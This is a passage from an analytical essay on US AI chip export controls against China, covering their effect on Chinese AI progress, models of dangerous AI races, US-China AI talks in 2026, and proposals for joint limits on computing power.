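Nvidia's main argument against the controls, as in the fight over the GAIN AI Act, is that they give Huawei customers and money, and eventually software that could help it win buyers abroad. Cryptopolitan reported that Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport, called the worldwide spread of such software "the real nightmare scenario" for Nvidia.

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia, at least on paper, as the main source of AI computing power in China, and attributed this to the halt in Nvidia's official exports. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* also describes pressure on Chinese buyers to meet up to 80% of their needs from domestic suppliers.

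But that pressure comes from Beijing, which supports the reply that China would have pursued self-sufficiency without the controls. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the AI chip controls, and its five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 already made technological self-reliance a priority. IFP expects Beijing to create demand for Huawei's chips regardless of what the United States sells, for instance by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. China's delay in allowing in Nvidia's H200 is the best evidence for this. Still, American restrictions may have sped up the effort by giving Chinese companies, many of which preferred Nvidia, their own reason to want self-sufficiency.

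Controls on AI chips give Huawei more customers, while controls on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limit how many chips it can make, but both sides tend to treat them as one policy. At present, supply is the tighter limit. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, another customer brings it a higher price and more money for research, but few extra chips this year. Nvidia's argument therefore looks weak in 2026, though it will probably grow stronger. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory factories to expand quickly and the memory shortage to ease by 2028. From then on, a protected home market could raise Huawei's output as well as its income.

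Huawei was not selling AI chips abroad in late 2025, and *AI Frontiers* judged it unlikely to start before it could supply China. *AI Frontiers* also rejects the comparison with 5G phone networks, where buying Huawei's equipment meant using its software. An AI chip can run anyone's model, so selling Nvidia's chips does not ensure that buyers use American models. Sacks and Huang are right that software habits are hard to change, but keeping buyers on Nvidia's software mainly benefits Nvidia.

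### Nobody can observe a China without controls

To measure the effect of the controls, researchers would need to know how Chinese AI would have developed without them. They can't observe that, and several other things changed at about the same time. Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models lag American ones by an average of seven months covers only the period since 2023, so it gives no baseline from before the first controls. A gap also existed for other reasons, since American companies invented many of the methods and had far more money.

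A lack of money is the hardest of these factors to separate from a lack of chips. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that export controls and limited capital together restrict Chinese developers' access to compute. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Liang's remark suggests that DeepSeek would have bought more chips if it could, but it was funded by a hedge fund he also founded, and most start-ups have no such backer.

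A rough upper estimate can start from the $50 billion that Nvidia hoped China might spend in a year. At $40,000 each, that would buy 1.25 million B300s, which on paper have the power of more than 4 million H100s. China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a year of unrestricted buying might have tripled its compute. On the assumptions used above, tripling its compute would shorten the lag in Chinese models by about six months, and doubling it would shorten the lag by less than four.

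These figures are probably too high. Nvidia wanted the Chinese market to look valuable, and buyers also have to pay for servers and networks. With more American chips, Chinese companies would have had less reason to buy from Huawei, smuggle chips, rent computing power abroad or improve their methods. But more chips would also have let them run more experiments and perhaps discover better methods, which the formula leaves out. The controls most plausibly delayed Chinese AI by a few months, but the evidence does not rule out a delay close to zero or one of more than half a year.

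The wider gap in autumn 2026 does not show whether export controls have slowed Chinese AI. Artificial Analysis had changed its test, and American companies had begun to block distillation and to use their best models to speed up research. The November rule on rented chips cannot have caused the wider gap, because developers had finished the leading models before it could affect them. If the lead keeps growing through 2027, researchers will struggle to tell which of these changes was responsible.

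The controls have very probably limited China's compute and the quality of its chips. Without them, China would almost certainly have bought far more American chips before it began discouraging imports, and SMIC would have better chipmaking machines. It is less clear how much these limits have held back China's models.

### Has the delay bought any safety work?

There is little public evidence that any American developer has tested a model for longer, or held one back, because China was short of chips. But Amodei now uses America's lead over China as part of his case for a coordinated slowdown.

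American companies are using their lead to move faster. Qi reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought the main reason was probably that AI was helping with the research. Qi worries that this advantage will compound, because the company with the best model does research fastest and so builds the next one sooner. He accepts that nobody has yet shown a permanent difference of this kind between the United States and China. If he is right, chip controls would do more to preserve the American lead than the formula suggests, but each month spent on safety would also set the leader back further.

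The events of July 2026 could test the theory that a narrow lead makes companies careless. If the theory is right, American developers should have shortened their safety testing when Kimi K3 seemed to catch up, and lengthened it when the gap reopened. Researchers could compare how long companies tested models released before and after those dates. The comparison would be difficult because companies also learn to test faster, but it would be better evidence than anyone has offered so far.

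A delay can help even if no American company slows down. Moonshot lets anyone download Kimi K3, and it cannot withdraw the copies. Government testers found the model well behind the frontier at hacking. Hospitals, banks and software companies therefore have some months to fix weaknesses that the best American models can already find, before criminals can use a free model to look for them. Whatever the US government intends, this benefit depends on defenders using those months, and chip controls account for only part of the delay.

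## Do these campaigns make an AI race more dangerous?

A delay in Chinese AI could still leave the world less safe if the campaign for it makes the race more bitter or harder to stop. In 2017, while he worked at OpenAI, Dario Amodei warned that an AI race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". Paul Triolo quotes the warning against him in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay of 2025. Critics of the campaigns make four separate claims:

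- Controls are a hostile act that destroys the trust a joint slowdown would need. Triolo argues this, and so do some members of the effective altruism movement.
- Companies use the language of beating China against safety laws at home. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, has traced this with three co-authors.
- Advocates who campaign against China lose their standing as neutral parties, above all with Chinese researchers. The researcher Zilan Qian makes a version of this complaint.
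- Controls push China towards a separate chip industry that nobody can restrain later. Triolo warns of this, as does Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes the ChinAI newsletter.

Defenders of the controls reply that the race would exist without them, that a larger American lead eases the pressure to neglect safety, and that scarce chips give China a reason to negotiate. They add that safety laws would reduce the lead only slightly.

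### When a longer lead makes a race safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford, presents a mathematical model of the idea that a lead relieves pressure. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

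A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0, the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that both teams know each other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can do one of two things:

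1. It can let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it.
2. It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is worth about *s* − Δ to it.

The leader can afford more precautions until overtaking becomes the better choice for the follower. That happens when *s* rises above the point where the two values are equal:

*s* = Δ/*e*

If Δ/*e* is 1 or more, the leader takes every precaution. The numbers below are invented, but they show how controls could help or hurt.

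| Situation | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before controls | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Controls lengthen the lead | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| They also raise enmity by a third | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 40% |
| They raise enmity further | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| No controls, but diplomacy lowers enmity | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 25% |

Controls make this race safer only if they lengthen the lead by a larger proportion than they raise enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their calculation uses only the follower's, because the follower decides whether to gamble. For the United States and China, the danger therefore depends heavily on how much Chinese leaders would fear an American victory. Chip controls may increase both the American lead and that fear, while speeches about permanent American dominance increase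 only the fear. Advocates could therefore reduce the danger by changing how they talk, even if they kept asking for the same controls.

Ding cites the same paper in ChinAI to question whether a large American lead would be safer. But the passage he quotes is about the number of teams rather than the size of the lead, and it comes from a version of the model where each team knows only its own capability. When capabilities are public, as they roughly are when companies publish test results, a larger lead always makes the race safer in the model unless enmity also rises.

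A more serious problem is that the leading developer's closest rival is probably another American company. The best Chinese model ranked only twelfth on the Artificial Analysis index in early December 2026. If Δ is the gap between two companies in California, keeping chips from China does not widen it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) modelled a race among three companies, each of which gains commercially from arriving first but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Gan borrowed a scenario in which racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of compute each company could spend on making models more capable lengthened this period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.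 Making every company spend a quarter of its compute on safety, without limiting speed, reduced the chance only to 53.6%. When one company slowed down alone, its rivals also slowed, but by less.

These figures depend on assumptions that nobody can check, but the comparison is useful because chip controls set no common limit on American companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, doesn't set one either. It provides for safety audits but does not address how fast companies develop AI.

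There is also a little evidence about how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but raised the risk of a setback if the player won or tied.

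Players chose the unsafe option more often when they fell behind and less often when they were ahead. In one estimate, seeing an opponent act unsafely raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 80%. Being ahead made players more careful if they had just played safe, but had almost no effect if they had just taken a risk.

If governments and companies behaved like these players, controls would make the American side more careful and the Chinese side less careful. American developers who had won their lead by rushing might not slow down at all. However, the experiment did not support the hypotheses Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, and they found these patterns afterwards. Players in a laboratory game also don't have to consider voters, investors or an army.

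### Would there be a race without the campaigns?

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors about their research, dates the American fear of losing to China to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

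Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg used a similar argument in 2018, when he told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would cause the country to fall behind Chinese competitors. Military contractors such as Palantir and Scale AI then cited China when they asked for more defence spending on AI. Most of this happened before safety advocates began to campaign for chip controls, so the advocates did not create the race.

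The campaigns helped change what people thought the race was about. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors describe how officials in the Biden administration came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would let whoever built it first dominate permanently. They name Amodei, CSET and RAND among those who shaped this view. *Transformer* discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funded CSET and RAND under its earlier name, so this criticism comes from inside the same funding network.

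Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to decisive dominance a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. China's main national strategy for AI, the AI+ Initiative, is about using AI throughout the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI, and the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power for one large project.

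This is good evidence that Beijing was not running a crash programme. It is weaker evidence about the aims of Chinese companies, and several of them, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, say they want to build AGI. *Transformer* points out that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But Chinese companies might spend more if they had more money and could buy more chips, so low spending does not prove a lack of ambition. Competition between companies can also create a dangerous race without a government plan.

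Competition would exist anyway, as defenders of the controls argue, but critics are right that it could become much worse. If Chinese leaders still regard AI mainly as a way to improve the economy, American talk of a decisive lead gives them a reason to start treating it as a weapon. Advocates add to the problem when they write that "China" smuggles chips, because readers picture the government, although the known cases involve dealers and companies.

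### How the China argument works against safety laws

The same research describes how opponents of regulation use the AI race with China as an argument. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website with the warning that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, has argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that it said would help China gain "global AI superiority".

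The argument that competition with China is a reason not to regulate AI has a mixed record. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but in his veto message he objected mainly that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law, despite similar warnings about China. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI laws that described the country as in a race with its adversaries.

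Chip campaigns are unlikely to have caused much of this. Zuckerberg used the argument four years before the first controls. Several of its main users also oppose strict controls, including David Sacks. After DeepSeek showed how close the race was, Sacks praised Trump for cancelling President Biden's AI order. These people would probably have kept mentioning China even if safety advocates had stayed silent. But advocates who adopt the same language can no longer respond that a race is the wrong way to think about AI.

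Scott Alexander, a blogger popular with safety advocates, accepts the idea of a race and works out how much safety laws would reduce the American lead. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he considers laws like SB 53, which make companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous abilities. He estimates the tests might cost $25 million, while training a future model would cost at least $25 billion. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity could raise the total to about 1% of training costs, and he adds another 1% for the next laws advocates are likely to want. If the United States has ten times as much compute as China, a 2% cost would reduce its advantage to about 9.8 times.

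The loss looks even smaller when measured in time. With American compute growing 3.3-fold a year and algorithms improving 2.8-fold, 2% of compute equals about three days of progress. Alexander also finds it inconsistent that some of the loudest critics of safety laws want to sell China advanced chips, which by his figures could cut the American advantage to about twofold.

His calculation is convincing for the laws he discusses, but it does not cover the measures that many safety advocates think necessary. A six-month pause would delay American developers more than fifty times as long as a 2% tax on compute would, and would use up most of the current American lead in models.

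### Have controls destroyed trust?

Triolo argues that an international system for AI safety cannot work without China, and that American policy has blocked progress towards one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Some critics in the effective altruism movement call the controls a declaration of hostility that could start an arms race by itself. Others reply that the controls don't fit the usual pattern of an arms race, because they slow China without speeding up the United States.

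Beijing has protested against nearly every round of controls, and it has often retaliated.

| US measure | Beijing's response |
|---|---|
| First AI chip controls, October 2022 | A complaint to the World Trade Organization in December |
| Tighter chip controls, October 2023 | New export licences for graphite, announced three days later |
| Controls on high-bandwidth memory, December 2024 | A ban the next day on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
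| Extension of trade blacklists to subsidiaries, September 2025 | Licences for many foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths; both governments then suspended their rules |
| Three chip bills join the Senate's defence package, July 2026 | A protest from the Chinese embassy in Washington |

Chow reported that the embassy's spokesman, Liu Chang, told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. Triolo also counts the rare-earth restrictions of spring 2025 as retaliation for American export controls, but China introduced them two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs. In each case, the restrictions did real harm, mostly to manufacturers who needed the minerals, but Beijing did not respond by refusing to discuss AI.

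Talks on AI often followed soon after new controls. The United States tightened its chip controls in October 2023. Brakel (2024), in *Panda vs. Eagle*, recalls that American and Chinese officials shared a stage at Britain's AI safety summit on 1 November. Two weeks later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to open a channel on AI. The channel produced one formal meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, where the Chinese delegates complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

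Beijing sometimes breaks off talks to punish Washington. In July 2024 it suspended discussions of nuclear arms control, but its stated reason was American weapons sales to Taiwan, not chip controls. The Cold War also gives some support to the campaigns' defenders. The United States and its allies began restricting technology sales to the Soviet Union in about 1950, and kept doing so while Washington and Moscow signed the major nuclear treaties of 1972, 1987 and 1991. However, the Soviet Union could build its own missiles, so the restrictions did not threaten to leave it permanently behind in the weapons being negotiated.

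### US-China contacts in 2026

The first official AI dialogue of Trump's second term began during a period of looser controls. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved nearly 880,000 chips for companies with Chinese ties. Three days later, American and Chinese delegations in Beijing discussed guardrails for AI and planned a protocol to keep the most powerful models from criminals and terrorists. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two countries' leaders had agreed on a dialogue between their governments, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

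Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the defenders' explanation, that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He was defending his own government's policy, and other explanations fit equally well. American models had recently found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, which would worry any government. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cited these discoveries to argue for official talks, since a model built in either country could cause harm anywhere. China had also taken part in talks in 2023 and 2024, when its models were behind but Washington was less confident about its lead.

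The United States and China kept talking about AI after American policy tightened again. The Senate's package of chip bills appeared in July. On 26 September, after a three-day summit in Washington, the two governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department announced its rule on rented chips. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

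This sequence is hard to reconcile with the claim that controls make cooperation impossible, but it doesn't show that they do no harm. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected the new curbs to test the fragile détente, and the two leaders left their dispute over chips unresolved. The agreements reached so far also require little trust, because neither side has promised to build AI more slowly or to let the other inspect its data centres. Talks might have gone further without the controls.

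In Shenzhen, the more visible obstacle to coordination was American policy on regulation. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, while Trump said that the United States opposed global rules. Xi risked little by making this appeal, and a country that is behind has an interest in slowing the leader. Still, the United States turned down the offer without finding out what China would accept. If advocates hoped that a long lead would make the United States more willing to negotiate limits, that had not happened by December 2026.

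### Have safety advocates lost credibility in China?

Anthropic published *2028*, its case for a longer American lead, on 14 May, the same day the delegations in Beijing were discussing guardrails. Liang and Hu (2026), in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, called the timing inexplicable and complained that the company had chosen tougher measures over dialogue. They wrote for *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, which would probably have attacked *2028* whenever it came out, but Anthropic made the criticism easy by publishing that day.

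Other Chinese commentators see commercial motives. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* reports that the technology site 36Kr treated Anthropic's accusations of distillation as lobbying, timed to help the company in a dispute with the Pentagon. If Chinese readers dismiss one warning about AI as a sales tactic, they may dismiss the next one too, even when it concerns a danger to everyone.

At least one researcher, the Chinese physicist Yao Shunyu, acted on such feelings by leaving Anthropic for Google DeepMind after less than a year. asiabits' *Chinese AI star leaves Anthropic over China rhetoric* reports that he left mainly because the company had called China an "adversarial nation" and had cut off the subsidiaries of Chinese firms. Yao's complaint concerned one company's conduct, so it may be weak evidence of how Chinese researchers regard the Center for AI Safety or IAPS.

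The harm may be greatest for people in China who share the advocates' fears. At a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, one Chinese participant said that the first line of Trump's AI Action Plan, which describes a race for "global dominance", made it very hard to argue for guardrails in China. Safety advocates cannot control what the White House publishes, but they can choose whether to use similar language.

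Chinese supporters of AI safety have nevertheless gained influence while the controls were in force. Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, listed signs of this in September 2024. Xi Jinping had sent a letter of praise to Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who had warned that reckless AI development could threaten humanity. Xi had also raised AI risk at a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee, and universities in Beijing and Shanghai had backed a new Chinese AI safety network. All of this came less than a year after the United States tightened its controls in October 2023.

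Organisations that support the controls still attend meetings with Chinese scientists. Triolo notes that people from Anthropic, OpenAI and RAND met Chinese scientists in Singapore in 2025, at a meeting that produced a shared list of safety research priorities. No leading Chinese AI company attended. He adds that American blacklists make it harder for some Chinese organisations to take part in such events. The blacklists are a more direct barrier than opinions of Anthropic, and advocates could ask for exemptions for safety research without giving up chip controls.

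AI safety advocates also do not all agree. Brakel argued for cooperation, saying that a race makes sense only if somebody can win it and that nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than people. Groups that have stayed out of the chip campaigns can still act as intermediaries. That would be harder if Chinese officials decided that "AI safety" was just the American name for containing China, a confusion Qian fears.

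### Could a separate chip industry escape every future limit?

Triolo thinks the controls have sped up the growth of a Chinese chip industry that the United States cannot influence. In ChinAI, Ding adds that chip supply chains may shift in ways that avoid later controls, and that this problem grows if AI takes a decade or more to transform economies. Alexander and Amodei reply that China would build such an industry anyway.

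How much a separate Chinese chip industry would add to the danger of a race depends on who could restrain it. If China made all its own chips, the United States could no longer slow China's progress by refusing sales. The two governments could still agree to limit Chinese chips, since inspectors can count the chips in a data centre whoever made them. But such a treaty would be harder to verify, because security features in Nvidia's chips would not cover Huawei's, and inspectors would need to know about every Chinese chip factory.

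The campaigns may work against their own aims by reducing what outsiders know about Chinese chip production. Foreign engineers currently visit Chinese factories to maintain machines from ASML and other suppliers, which gives outsiders some idea of where the machines are and how much they are used. The original MATCH Act proposed a ban on servicing, which would slow those factories but also end the engineers' visits. The softer version, which allows servicing with American permission, would let outsiders keep more of this knowledge.

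Triolo's most serious warning concerns Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips for American AI companies. He argues that if Beijing believed those companies were close to AGI, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not. Brakel also thinks a rival facing a decisive American advantage might strike first. The danger would exist even without controls, because American companies could pull ahead by outspending their rivals. But controls weaken one reason for restraint, since China would lose more by destroying TSMC's factories if it could buy freely from TSMC's customers. There is no public evidence that AI has changed Beijing's plans for Taiwan, and an attack would do China enormous harm in other ways.

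### A joint limit on computing power

Some safety advocates want the United States and China to limit AI together. The campaign group PauseAI asks for an international pause under a treaty that includes China. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban only training runs above a set size. The main difference from the chip campaigns is that a joint limit would also bind American companies.

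*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, explains why restraint matters. They use a model in which developers are safe as long as their AI's capability stays below the level they know how to handle. Safety research raises that level, but if capability is about to exceed it, only slowing down will help. Racing gives safety researchers less time to study each system before a more powerful one replaces it.

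Gan's results support the same conclusion, since a common rule reduced risk far more than one company's caution did. A rule for American companies alone would bring part of this benefit, but how long it could last would depend on how far China is behind the frontier. A rule for both countries would not have this time limit, but China would have to agree to it.

Some critics within the movement think controls make the United States and China less likely to agree to limit AI development. They doubt that China would accept permanent inferiority, so they expect any agreement to set the same limit for both countries. American developers would then have to stop and let the Chinese catch up, which might take less than a year given the current gap between the two countries' models. If the United States had the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic recommends, the wait could be that long, and an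 American president would find it much harder to agree.

But a smaller stock of chips would also limit how quickly a country could break the agreement. China currently has about a seventh as much AI compute in total as the United States. If each country used all its chips, a forbidden training run that took American companies a month would take China about seven months. That gives American officials more time to detect cheating, which could make them more willing to sign. Chinese officials would worry that the United States, with about seven times as much compute, could break the agreement faster. A treaty that satisfied both countries would probably have to limit the American stock too, and none of the three chip bills would prepare for that.

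Triolo suggests starting smaller, by setting up regular talks on AGI, bringing Chinese companies into the Frontier Model Forum (an association of leading AI developers), and relaxing controls on chips for running models as a sign of good faith. Relaxing the chip controls might achieve little now, because China has ordered few H200s.

Triolo also wants the whole industry to publish its model weights, so that no country fears a secret breakthrough. Gan's model gives this some support. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. Gan cautions that real releases are late and incomplete. Publishing weights would also let anyone with a few chips use dangerous abilities, and a treaty on large data centres could not undo that.

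People who want talks disagree about how much to expect from them. Semafor reported in May that even some supporters were wary of trusting China, that sceptics feared a dialogue could backfire, and that the disagreement did not follow party lines. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. A limit on computing power would require Trump to accept the kind of international rule he rejected in Shenzhen, and Xi to let foreigners inspect Chinese data centres, which he did not offer when he called for cooperation.
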